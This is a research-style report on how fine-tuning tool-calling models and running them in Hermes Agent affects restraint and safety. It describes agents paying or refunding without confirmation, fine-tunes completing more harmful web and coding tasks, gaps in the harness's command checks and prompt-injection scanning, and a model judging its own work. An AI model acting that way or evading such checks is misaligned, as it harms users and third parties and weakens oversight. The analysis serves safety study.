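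| Correctly making no call, non-live | 240 | 89.58% | 82.50% |
| Correctly making no call, live | 884 | 85.29% | 69.12% |

Wrong calls rose from 130 to 273 on the live irrelevance items and from 25 to 42 on the non-live ones. On the rest of the benchmark, the fine-tune got 327 more items right than Ministral. The one-point multi-turn change is well within the range of chance.

The single-turn gains are real but uneven. BFCL's non-live score averages over categories of very different sizes, so 150 items in Java and JavaScript, where Ministral scored 20% and 32%, account for 6.3 of the 14.25 points gained. The 4-bit comparison also somewhat overstates the fine-tune's advantage, because compression to four bits made Ministral less accurate. With eight bits per weight, Ministral answered 48 more items correctly than with four, about 1% of the benchmark's 4,441, while the fine-tune answered 8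 fewer. At eight bits, the non-live gain shrinks to 11.62 points and the live gain to 11.03, and the multi-turn score falls by a point.

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The company screened its four external sources for overlap with BFCL and found that each overlapped with 0.9% to 1.4% of the benchmark's items. It then dropped another 643 rows while assembling the data. However, the screening could not cover the data Mistral used to train the base release.

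The loss of restraint is harder to interpret. Ministral's accuracy figures don't distinguish missing calls from incorrect ones, so some of its apparent restraint may have been a general tendency not to make calls, as with Command R in the earlier experiments. Ministral made a call on 13 of the 16 "relevance" items, in which at least one function does fit, and the fine-tune made one on 14, but 16 items are far too few to settle the question.

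The fine-tune's level of restraint is not unusual either. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading unmodified models averaged only 80.2% on irrelevance detection, with error rates of up to 37.5% among open models. A reader could therefore tell that fine-tuning had made the model worse only by comparing the fine-tune's scores with those of its own base release.

### Why the headline scores hide the loss

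BFCL summarises single-turn and multi-turn ability in three blocks (non-live, live and multi-turn), all of which exclude the irrelevance items. The 13- and 14-point gains would have been just as large if the fine-tune had made a wrong call on every one of those items. OculusMindAI therefore included the irrelevance categories in its main results and pointed out that the three blocks omit them.

The leaderboard's overall score does include them, but with little weight. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a testing tool, gives the formula as

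Overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

where "agentic" covers web search and memory, and "hallucination" covers the two irrelevance categories. OculusMind did not run the agentic tests and so published no overall score. If the agentic score had stayed the same, the fine-tune's overall score would have risen by 1.6 to 1.9 points, depending on how one averages the irrelevance categories. Even a score that counts restraint would thus have ranked the fine-tune above Ministral.

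In half of the multi-turn block's 800 conversations, the user leaves out a necessary detail or the harness withholds a necessary function, and the model is supposed to ask before acting. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring program skips the turn where the model asks, so asking gains it nothing. If the model asks a second time, it fails the item, because the scripted user never answers questions.

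Liu and Han matched 223 of these incomplete requests with their complete versions to test whether a model tried to make a change, such as placing an order, only when it had the details it needed. They then added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it not to ask. Its official score on items with a missing detail rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, but the share of incomplete turns on which it tried to make a change also rose, from 11.4% to 22.8%. Its accuracy in deciding when to act did not detectably change.

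OculusMindAI cites the fine-tune's low score on conversations with a missing function (7.5%, compared with 9.5% for Ministral) as evidence that it did not get better at asking. The score is not evidence either way. If a future fine-tune makes a large multi-turn gain, it might only be quicker to act.

### A model its makers declined to deploy

Before training, OculusMindAI set four conditions for using the fine-tune in its products. At least one BFCL category had to improve by more than chance, none could get worse by more than chance, both results had to hold over three training runs, and the model had to do at least as well as Ministral on a private suite of recorded agent tasks. The fine-tune met only the first condition. It passed 45 of the 62 cases in the private suite, while Ministral passed 52. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all 62, after OculusMindAI had excluded five cases it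 judged faulty.

Nine cases that Ministral had passed now failed, and two that it had failed now passed. This is only suggestive evidence of a regression, though the company treats it as clear. If improvements and failures were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time. Outsiders can't check the result because the suite is unpublished and its scoring relies partly on a judge model. A regression would fit the BFCL results, since OculusMind reports that much of its agents' correct behaviour is making no call or choosing a specialised tool over a general one. The 53 in-house examples may also have been too few to teach the model that behaviour among more than 14,000 others. The company does not claim to have separated the two explanations.

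The company cancelled the second and third training runs after the first failed, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance differences between runs. In Kovalenko and Redchych's experiments, two runs of the same plain fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds differed by 1 to 3 points. If that is typical, the 16-point loss on live irrelevance items is very unlikely to be due to chance, though this is less certain for the 7-point loss on non-live items.

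OculusMindAI published the model anyway, as a research release. It argues that anyone can check the single-turn gains, that other developers can learn from a recipe that improves a public benchmark while harming real work, and that the measurements of Ministral are useful in themselves. The company advises against using the fine-tune in production agents, but the Apache 2.0 licence permits that use, and the model's Hugging Face page includes commands for connecting it to agent programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

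### How far training can preserve restraint

The same recipe did more damage to a stronger model. When OculusMindAI applied it to Qwen3.5-4B, the non-live score rose by only 5 points, the multi-turn score fell from 37.12% to 29.25%, and correct abstention on the 240 non-live items fell from 86.25% to 46.25%. The company has not released that model, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Kovalenko and Redchych independently found a similar pattern with partly overlapping training data. After they removed the stock refusals, correct abstention fell from 88.8% to 75.0% in Qwen3-4B and from 81.2% to 35.4% in Qwen3-1.7B. It hardly changed in Falcon3-3B, which started at only about 35%.

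Fine-tuning does not always cause a loss this large. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tunes on three different collections made only 6, 11 and 17 wrong calls on the 240 non-live items. The model with 11 wrong calls was trained on ToolACE, which is also the largest single source in OculusMind's mixture, so ToolACE by itself does not necessarily cause such a loss. The remaining errors resemble those of other fine-tunes. For instance, one model responded to a request about traffic laws in Texas by calling a function that searches for lawsuits.

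Kovalenko and Redchych tried two kinds of negative example to repair the damage in Qwen3-4B. In the first, they removed the tool that a request needed, so the model had to decline. This left correct abstention on the non-live items at 75.0%, probably because BFCL always offers a plausible-looking function. In the second, they replaced a request's tools with others from the same topic that could not do the job, and kept the cases where the unmodified model declined. With 1,500 of these examples in the mixture, correct abstention rose to 89.6%, level with the base release.

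Repairing the irrelevance score made the model more likely to act without permission in online shopping tasks. The system prompt told the model to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. On difficult office tasks, which used tools familiar from training, fine-tuning had cut breaches of this and related rules from 0.15 to 0.004 per task. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in 547 online shopping tasks, where all the tools were new to the fine-tuned model. The unmodified model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times, the fine-tuned model 24 times, and the version with the repaired irrelevance score 64 times. Anyone who checked only BFCL would have judged the repaired version as restrained as the base release.

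Prompting probably won't restore what training has removed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls at every difficulty level, including on tasks that needed a tool.

### Irrelevant requests and harmful ones

None of these tests measures whether OculusMind-ToolCall-8B refuses harmful requests. In an irrelevance item, the request is harmless and the right tool is missing, whereas in a harmful agent task the tool usually fits the request, as when someone asks an assistant with access to medical records for a stranger's file. A model could become worse at recognizing that no tool fits without becoming worse at refusing harmful requests. Experiments that trained other models on harmless agent tasks and then tested them on harmful ones have produced conflicting results.

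OculusMindAI ran no dedicated safety evaluation. Its private suite includes nine cases labelled "safety", of which Ministral passed eight and the fine-tune seven. A difference of one case could easily be chance. The company has not checked whether Mistral's safety training survived the fine-tuning, and acknowledges that a model that declines irrelevant calls less often should also be tested on other kinds of refusal.

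## From fine-tuned model to long-running agent: Nous Research's Hermes

Hermes Agent, a harness that can keep one conversation going for weeks, is one of the programs that can run OculusMind-ToolCall-8B. Its developer, Nous Research, also trains a family of open-weight models called Hermes. The harness accepts almost any model, and the Hermes models also run in other harnesses. Nous has documented both, which makes it possible to examine how the weights and the software each contribute to an agent's behaviour.

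### Where the Hermes models start

The Hermes models could call tools by August 2024. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes fine-tunes of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. These models write their tool calls in a format that Nous had published. Examples of tool use, agent work and answering from retrieved documents made up 4.3% of the training data, or 17 million of 390 million tokens.

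A year later, Teknium, Jin and colleagues trained Hermes 4 on about 19 billion tokens, almost 50 times as many (*Hermes 4 Technical Report*, 2025). They built two models on Llama 3.1 again and a third, with 14 billion parameters, on Alibaba's Qwen3. Hermes 4.3 has 36 billion parameters and starts from ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Base, according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*.

Some of the Hermes 4 training data came from models attempting tool calls. A model reasoned about a request and wrote one or more calls, and a program accepted the attempt only if the calls fully matched a reference answer. As described, this check gives no credit for asking a question or declining. The report also lists Morph Labs as a sponsor of "terminal agent data", so the training data evidently included recordings of agents working at a command line.

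Unlike OculusMind's fine-tune, Hermes 4 14B and Hermes 4.3 start from models that their developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. The Llama-based versions seem to as well, since Nous uses Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's finished product, only for comparison. These models therefore never had the refusals that Meta or Alibaba trained into their own releases. Hermes 4 14B shares its early training with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B but had a different final stage.

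The scores that Nous published for the two siblings show how unevenly results carry over. The first three rows are with reasoning switched on.

| Test | Qwen3 14B | Hermes 4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 61.2 | 42.5 |
| Willingness to answer (RefusalBench), reasoning on | 42.2 | 74.3 |
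| Willingness to answer (RefusalBench), reasoning off | 23.4 | 39.9 |

Hermes scored nearly the same as Qwen on knowledge, lower on programming, and very differently on refusals.

### What Nous measured about refusals

RefusalBench, Nous's own test, has 166 handwritten prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each reply is a refusal. The model earns points for answering in most categories, so a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. The exceptions are harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm, where the model earns points for refusing. Because the score combines both kinds of points, it can't be converted into a refusal rate.

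The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 with reasoning and 43.2 without, compared with 21.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, 11.3 for GPT-5 and 5.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning can also make a model less willing to answer. Cogito 405B, another company's fine-tune of the same Llama model, scored 15.4 with reasoning and 12.1 without, both below Llama's score. Nous reports that Hermes 4.3 has the highest score of all popular models, open or closed.

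Reasoning raised Hermes 4 14B's score by 34 points and Qwen3 14B's by 19. In the SEAM experiments on computer-using agents, reasoning had sharply reduced harmful actions. The two tests measure different things, but a deployer can't assume that reasoning will make a model more cautious about everything.

RefusalBench consists of chat prompts and doesn't measure how harmful or useful an answer is. The results tables in the Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 reports contain no test of tool calling, and none of the published scores covers a long agent run. Outside researchers have tested a Hermes model with a tool at least once. Nawal and colleagues had Hermes 3 fetch web pages, a task very different from working overnight as an agent. Their refusal training cut the share of harmful requests on which the model made harmful calls by 55 percentage points, so that share must have been at least 55% before the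 training.

### The case for control by the user

Nous deliberately removed refusals from the Hermes 3 training data. Teknium and colleagues argue that a language model has very little agency except through the systems people build around it. They say guardrails therefore belong in those systems, because putting them in the model closes off whole lines of thought in advance. Nous wants the model to follow its system prompt exactly and leave moral judgements to the user, an approach the *Hermes 4 14B* model card describes as "aligned to you".

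The GAP results on unmodified models give this view some support. If written refusals protect so poorly once a model has tools, and an outside layer can limit the damage, it makes sense to move the protection into the harness. People also have ordinary reasons to want a model that does what its owner asks, such as writing dark fiction or keeping sensitive work on their own computers.

But the argument depends on someone building the guarded system, and the weights work just as well without one. A model that follows its system prompt closely also depends heavily on what that prompt contains. Nous found that with an empty system prompt, the largest Hermes 3 does not necessarily behave like a helpful assistant. Teknium and colleagues changed the label on Hermes 4's turns from "assistant" to "me" and, with a suitable system prompt, often got a different persona with fewer disclaimers. They present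 this flexibility as a strength, and it may be one for a writer. In an agent, though, part of the system prompt comes from files that the agent or a stranger has written.

### What Hermes Agent does

The documentation index for Nous Research's Hermes Agent lists more than 21 messaging platforms through which people can reach the agent, including Telegram, Slack, WhatsApp and email. The agent can run commands, edit files, browse the web, and start subagents, which are separate agents with their own conversations and terminals. It runs on models from Nous, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or on any server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. That server can be a program on the owner's laptop, so the agent can also run on a downloaded fine-tune.

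The agent keeps two text files between sessions, one with up to 2,200 characters of its own notes and the other with up to 1,375 characters about the user. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, it saves to these files without being asked, and the harness adds their contents to the system prompt at the start of each session. The agent also writes "skills", instruction documents for tasks it may face again. It can later change or delete any of them, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*.

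### Plugging in a derivative, step by step

Suppose the owner of the laptop with the full disk has used Hermes Agent with a large hosted model for months, then switches to a local derivative such as OculusMind-ToolCall-8B to save money.

The owner starts a server that loads the derivative's weights, then enters the server's address in the harness's settings. The tools, notes, skills and scheduled jobs stay in place, so an 8-billion-parameter model now works from notes and procedures that a much larger model wrote for itself.

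When a session opens, the harness assembles a system prompt from the agent's notes, an index of skills and any instruction files in the current project folder. The prompt is different for every owner and changes as the agent adds to its notes. A developer's refusal test, by contrast, uses a system prompt the testers chose.

The owner then asks for more disk space. The agent loop runs as usual, and the harness checks each command against a list of dangerous patterns before running it. After the reply, a review runs in the background and may save a note or revise a skill. By default, the model that did the work also does this review, and it can save a note without approval.

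The owner can set a standing goal for a longer task. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, a judge model reads the end of the agent's last response after each turn and decides whether the goal is met. If not, the harness tells the agent to continue, for up to 20 turns by default. The judge is the owner's main model unless the owner picks another, so by default the fine-tuned model assesses its own work. If the judge fails or returns something unreadable, the harness treats the verdict as "continue".

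Switching the main model also affects scheduled jobs. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* states that a job runs on whatever main model is set when it starts, unless the owner has tied it to a particular model or set a separate default for scheduled jobs. Without either setting, if the owner tests a nightly clean-up on the large model and then switches to the derivative, the clean-up will run on the derivative that same night without being tested again.

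The next table compares these decisions with the base-release tests described so far, such as those of Concordia AI and the K2-Horizon team.

| What the derivative now decides | Did those tests cover this kind of decision? |
|---|---|
| Whether to refuse a request in chat | Yes, for the developer's own weights |
| Which tool to call, and with what arguments | In some releases, mostly as a test of ability |
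| Whether to obey an instruction hidden in a file | In K2-Horizon's 40 injection tasks |
| What to save for future sessions | No |
| Whether its own work is finished | No |
| How to carry out jobs set up under another model | No |

### Nous's safeguards

Nous Research's argument calls for guardrails, and its *Security* describes eight layers of them, including command approval, protected files, containers and limits on who may message the agent. If a command matches the list of dangerous patterns, a second model call rates its risk. The harness runs low-risk commands, blocks clearly dangerous ones, and asks the owner about uncertain ones. If the owner doesn't answer within five minutes, the command does not run. In scheduled jobs, the harness blocks any command that needs a person's approval. A few catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole file system, never run under any setting.

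These defaults are cautious, but the list checks the form of a command, not the value of the file it affects. Deleting a folder with `rm -r` matches a listed pattern, but deleting a single file with `rm thesis.docx` doesn't. In a local session where the owner typed the request and can answer prompts, a Python script can also delete files through Python's own functions without triggering a prompt. Two models attempting the same deletion could therefore face different safeguards if one tends to use shell commands and the other Python. An owner who gets tired of prompts can also answer "always", and the harness will then allow that kind of command in future sessions, including unattended ones.

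A container gives firmer protection because it keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the computer. However, commands run directly on the host unless the owner chooses a container, according to the *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026). Inside a container, the harness skips the dangerous-command checks on the grounds that nothing there can harm the host. The container protects the thesis on the laptop, but not an online account whose password or key the owner has passed into it. Nous Research warns that code running there can read such keys and send them elsewhere.

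The policy assumes one trusted operator and aims to protect that person from the model's actions. It covers accidents well but does little to protect third parties from an operator who intends harm, because the operator controls the approvals and can switch most of them off. Refusals built into the weights are one of the few obstacles to that kind of misuse, and Hermes models have fewer of them by design. The harness therefore makes up for part of what Nous left out of the weights, mainly protection for the operator.

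### What long runs add

Mistakes in a chat end with the chat, but an agent with memory can save them. Nous Research reports that its memory tool once had a "replace" action that overwrote a whole entry. Models used it as if it swapped a single phrase, which erased the other facts in the entry, so Nous removed the action. If an agent makes such a mistake in the third of 30 sessions and nobody notices, the 27 later sessions all start from the damaged entry.

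The most common complaint about memory is that the agent promised to remember something and had forgotten it by the next session. In most of these cases, the model had written the promise without calling the memory tool. This is the reverse of the runs in which a model refused in words and then acted. Nous reports that it happens often with local models under about 30 billion parameters and with models that are weak at tool calling. OculusMind's fine-tune is far below that size, and its benchmark scores don't show whether making better single calls would fix this.

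Errors also build up within a single task, which may be one reason Ministral did so much worse on BFCL's longer conversations than on single calls. An early wrong step can spoil everything that depends on it, and a goal that runs for 20 turns has many chances to go wrong. As a remedy that doesn't rely on a model's opinion, Nous lets the owner attach a command, such as a set of software tests, that must succeed before the judge may declare the goal met.

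During a long run, the agent also reads more outside text, such as web pages, messages and project files, any of which may contain an instruction from a stranger. Hermes Agent scans project files for suspicious wording before loading them. It runs a similar scan on notes before saving them, since an instruction planted in memory would return in every later session. Nous Research describes the patterns in its file scanner as heuristics that do not detect intent. A differently worded instruction could get past them, and the outcome would then depend on how the fine-tuned model responds. The K2-Horizon team tested its own release on injected instructions, but further training could make a model more or less resistant to them.

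Outside material can be harmful even when it contains no instructions. In May 2026, someone poisoned version 2.4.6 of mistralai, a Python package. An agent that installs software overnight could install such a version before anyone has reported it. When Hermes Agent starts, it checks the packages in its own Python environment against a list of known bad versions, but this helps only once the problem is known.

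Finally, nobody reviews most of the steps. Kovalenko and Redchych's shopping tasks showed that fine-tuning can make a model more likely to skip a required confirmation, and in an unattended run the owner may not notice until later. Hermes Agent would require confirmation for some comparable actions, namely filling in a payment card from its vault and exceeding a spending limit the owner has set for an outside service. But its list of dangerous patterns is written for shell commands, and a refund made through a connected service the owner trusts need not involve one. The owner can cancel a scheduled job that is going wrong, but Nous Research points out that this does not undo what the job has already done.

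### Separating the weights from the harness

Hermes Agent's command rules stay the same when the owner changes models. Nous Research attributes a command's rejection by the harness to the software's policy, and a model's declining to issue a command to the model itself. But by default, the judge that ends a goal and the reviewer that writes to memory both use the main model. Switching to a derivative therefore replaces the model behind the worker and both checkers, so a weakness in the new weights may affect both the work and the checks on it.

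An agent's ability can depend as much on its harness as on its model. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) compares harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 33.0% of them in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 51.8% in another harness at the same reasoning effort. In Codex at maximum effort, it solved only 37.3%. Changing the harness raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 12.4% to 40.0%. If a model failed at something when it was tested at its base release, the limit may therefore have been in the testers' harness.

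A fair test of a Hermes model as an agent would run Hermes 4 14B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B in Hermes Agent on the same tasks, with the same notes and approval settings. It would count the harmful commands each model attempts separately from those the harness lets through. Nous's RefusalBench scores of 74.3 and 42.2 already compare the two models in chat. The agent test would need two versions, one with the default judge and reviewer and one with a fixed third model in both roles. It would also have to run over many sessions so that the models' own notes had time to affect their behaviour.

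## Training on harmless agent tasks: two experiments that point different ways

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, also showed that deliberately harmful examples do more damage, as Plaut (2026) recounts in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. Other researchers then saw similar losses after training on mathematics and medical knowledge. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) looked for dataset features, such as wording and toxicity, that accompany weaker safeguards.

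Most of this research tested models in chat, but developers who fine-tune models for tool calling train them on agent tasks and want them to act. Two experiments come closer to that situation. In one, training on harmless tasks made agents carry out many more harmful requests. In the other, a model kept most of the safety it had learned after it was later trained for helpfulness.

### Harmful requests after harmless training

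In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLM-4-9B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model on recorded web tasks and, separately, on coding tasks. The recordings show an agent completing ordinary work and contain no harmful requests.

For the web agents, the team built WebDojo, a test with seven imitation websites, including a shop, a forum and a file-sharing service. One harmful task is to buy cocaine at the shop, and its harmless counterpart is to buy bananas. The tasks are short, and most harmful ones take two steps. A program checks the resulting page to see whether the agent succeeded and searches the agent's replies for stock refusal phrases. For the coding agents, the team used 2,085 tasks from an existing test, RedCode-Exec, such as deleting the file that stores a computer's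 user accounts.

Fine-tuning raised Llama's success on a separate set of 165 ordinary web tasks from 2.42% to 22.42%. Llama's completion rate on WebDojo's harmful tasks rose from 23.81% to 61.90%, and its refusal rate fell from 31.75% to 7.94%. The table gives all six before-and-after comparisons. The last column is calculated from the published rates and assumes that no run counts as both a refusal and a completion.

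| Model and task type | Harmful completion rate | Refusal rate | Completion rate when the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 35% → 67% |
| GLM, web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 28% → 57% |
| Qwen, web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 15% → 65% |
| Llama, coding | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% | 51% → 68% |
| GLM, coding | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen, coding | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% | 62% → 89% |

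Harmful completion rose every time, but refusals did not always fall. Qwen refused more of the harmful web tasks after fine-tuning, though the increase was only from 2 to 8 of 63 tasks. Hahm and colleagues also fine-tuned two closed models for coding through their developers' services, and harmful completion rose in both. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed, from 40% to 37%.

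### Lost refusals or added skill?

An agent that can barely operate a website will fail at harmful tasks as well as ordinary ones. Before fine-tuning, Llama completed 15 of the 63 harmful web tasks and refused 20. It did neither in the other 28, which usually means the agent got lost or gave up. Some of the rise in completions after fine-tuning may therefore come from better browsing rather than greater willingness.

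The two can be separated roughly. If r is the refusal rate and s is the completion rate among tasks that the model does not refuse, then

harmful completion rate = (1 − r) × s

If fine-tuning had only made Llama refuse less, and Llama had still completed 35% of the harmful web tasks it attempted, its harmful completion rate would have risen 8 points, from 24% to 32%. The actual rise was 38 points. If the higher completion rate on attempted tasks is counted first, the drop in refusals accounts for 16 points. So between a fifth and two fifths of the rise comes from Llama refusing less, and the rest comes from it completing more of the tasks it attempted.

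Lost refusals explain none of the rise in harm on web tasks for the other two models, GLM and Qwen, which refused slightly more often after fine-tuning. On coding tasks, they explain all of the rise for GLM. Fine-tuning raised its success on ordinary coding-agent tasks from 22.58% to 72.58%, but its completion rate on the harmful tasks it did not refuse stayed at 73%. The rise in harm has at least two causes, in proportions that vary with the model and the kind of task, although Hahm and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between capability and safety.

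However, s doesn't depend only on skill. An agent may avoid harm without a stock refusal phrase, for instance by warning the user or doing something milder, and fine-tuning may have made that less common too. Llama's coding result is weak evidence of this, because its s rose from 51% to 68% although its success on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.77%. But in those ordinary tasks the agent writes code to do chores in a simulated household, such as putting a hot apple in a fridge, so the unchanged score doesn't rule out that it got better at handling files and networks.

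Harmless versions of the harmful tasks are a useful comparison because they need nearly the same clicks. In a related test on some of WebDojo's tasks, the three fine-tuned agents completed 69% to 76% of the harmless versions and 53% to 63% of the harmful ones, so harmfulness reduced completion by only 10 to 18 percentage points. The preprint doesn't report the same comparison for the base releases, which would show how much reluctance fine-tuning removed.

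For someone deploying a derivative, added skill is no comfort, because it can raise harmful completion without any change in refusals.

### How stable the figures are

Hahm and colleagues (2026) reported different web figures in the version published at the AAAI conference. Llama's harmful completion rate rises from 32.88% to 64.38% and its refusal rate falls from 26.03% to 6.85%, similar to the preprint. But Qwen's harmful completion rate starts at 49.32% instead of 14.29%, so it rises by 11 points instead of 43. The new percentages correspond to 73 harmful tasks, while the preprint used 63. Ten more tasks could add at most ten completions, but Qwen's starting count went from 9 to 36, so the runs or the scoring must also have changed. The size of Qwen's rise on the web is therefore unreliable. The coding figures are the same in both versions.

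All the web results also depend on a line in the agents' prompt instructing them to try their best not to reject the user's demand. The line was there before and after fine-tuning, so the comparison is still valid, but it probably lowered every refusal rate. A harness without that line could show a larger or smaller drop in refusals.

### Why refusals go missing, and a remedy

Hahm and colleagues looked at how the agents begin their replies. When the unmodified Llama refused a WebDojo task, its reply always opened with a phrase such as "I can't". For the request to buy cocaine, it gave "I" a 77% chance of being the first word. After fine-tuning, it gave a 99% chance to "#", the symbol that opens the comment before each click in the training examples. The fine-tune had taught the model a format in which every reply starts with an action, which excluded the usual opening of a refusal.

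The fine-tuned agents still represented harmful requests as harmful. The team trained a simple classifier to tell harmful chat requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity, then applied it to the agents. It labelled the requests harmful when given activity averaged over the request, but harmless when given activity from the last position before the reply. Rodríguez and colleagues had found much the same in unmodified models with tools.

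If the opening words matter so much, the harness can supply them. In a crude trial, the team started every reply of the fine-tuned Llama with "I can't". The agent then refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The method worked poorly on harmful coding tasks, 48.1% of which the agent still carried out.

The starting figures in the paper's table for this trial differ from its main results. The table lists the same fine-tuned agent, without the prefix, at 76.2% harmful completion and no refusals on the web, compared with 61.9% and 7.9% in the main results. For ordinary coding tasks, it lists 84.3% instead of 71.8%. Part of the coding difference may come from the choice of tasks, because 84.3% matches 113 of the full 134 tasks, while the main results exclude ten that the team had used for tuning. Neither version of the paper explains the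 web figures. The prefix would look more effective against the table's starting figures than against the main results, which are the safer baseline.

The team's remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening sentence. GPT-4o proposes candidates, and the software tests each one on a handful of tasks. A candidate's score is the rate at which the agent refuses harmful tasks plus the rate at which it doesn't refuse harmless ones. The best candidates go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. For Llama's web agent, the best-scoring sentence is about assisting with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones, written as a code comment to fit the agent's format.

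With that sentence in place, Llama refused 79.4% of harmful web tasks and completed 9.5%. Across the three web agents, PING raised refusals by an average of 68.3 points in the preprint and 66.2 in the published version, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by less than two points. In coding, the average gain was 44.6 points, with Gemini reaching a refusal rate of 69%, Llama 36% and Qwen 30%. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and replies, raised Llama and Qwen to 39% each.

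The sentence's position also matters. When the team optimised a similar sentence and put it at the end of the request to Llama, the agent refused only 14.3% of harmful web tasks. PING therefore needs a harness that can write the start of the model's reply, which anyone running open weights can set up. But like other safeguards outside the model, the sentence is not included with the downloaded weights.

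### When the request is legitimate but risky

Plaut, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a different kind of failure. His experiments use ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the results of its tool calls. A few of the requests are harmful, but most are things a user might reasonably want. One is almost the same as the earlier disk-cleaning example. Another asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

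A third model reads the record of each run and gives it two scores from 0 to 3. The safety score falls when the agent takes risky actions without asking, and the helpfulness score depends on whether it completes the task. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and changed the prescription, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

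All 19 open-weight models that Plaut initially tested scored poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity when they should have gathered information. The 19 comprise 13 distinct sets of weights, some of which Plaut ran with reasoning on and off or at different levels of compression. Plaut excluded models that couldn't handle the tasks reasonably well. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the 19 models' safety scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.42, while GPT-5 scored 2.28. The same judge rated GPT-5 at least as helpful as any of them, so safe behaviour doesn't have to make a model less helpful.

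Plaut had expected helpfulness training to ruin safe behaviour, as it had in research on chat. But the models showed little safe behaviour to begin with, so he trained four of them (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Microsoft's Phi-4) first for safety and then for helpfulness.

Both stages used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of runs at the same task. For a task x, a preferred run y⁺ and a rejected run y⁻, the training reduces

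L = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from the start of that stage, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model learns to favour the preferred run over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy does. A smaller β lets it drift further from that copy. For the safety stage the preferred run was the one with the higher safety score, and for the helpfulness stage the one with the higher helpfulness score.

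Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half. He scored each model with a judge that had not ranked its training data. The table averages his published scores over the four models and both judges, for β = 0.05.

| Training added to the base release | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
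| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

To measure how much survived, Plaut takes the gap in safety between a model trained only for safety and one trained only for helpfulness. Persistence is the share of that gap that remains after the safety-trained model has also had helpfulness training:

persistence = (Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)) / (Safety(S) − Safety(H))

Here S stands for safety training, H for helpfulness training, and S,H for the two in that order. A persistence of 0 means the later helpfulness training erased the gain from safety training, and 1 means the whole gain remained. With the averages in the table, persistence is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or about 84%. Plaut also reports 84% for β = 0.1. Individual models range from 64% to 105%, and a value above 100% is probably noise.

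The reverse order gave a very different result. When safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gap survived, on average.

### How hard did the later training push?

Plaut acknowledges that his helpfulness training may not have worked, which would make any earlier training look durable. He is sceptical of this but has not ruled it out, and his scores give it some support. Average helpfulness in the base releases was 2.22 before helpfulness training and 2.21 after it, though Llama's score fell by about 0.3. In the safety-trained models, helpfulness training recovered 0.14 of the 0.73 points lost in safety training.

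The base releases may have had little room to improve, but the safety-trained models had plenty. Phi-4 regained the most helpfulness of the four, and with β = 0.05 it also had the lowest persistence, at 76%. This is only one model, but the result fits the suspicion that stronger fine-tuning would have undone more of the safety training. Hahm and colleagues' fine-tuning, by contrast, multiplied Llama's success on ordinary web tasks by nine.

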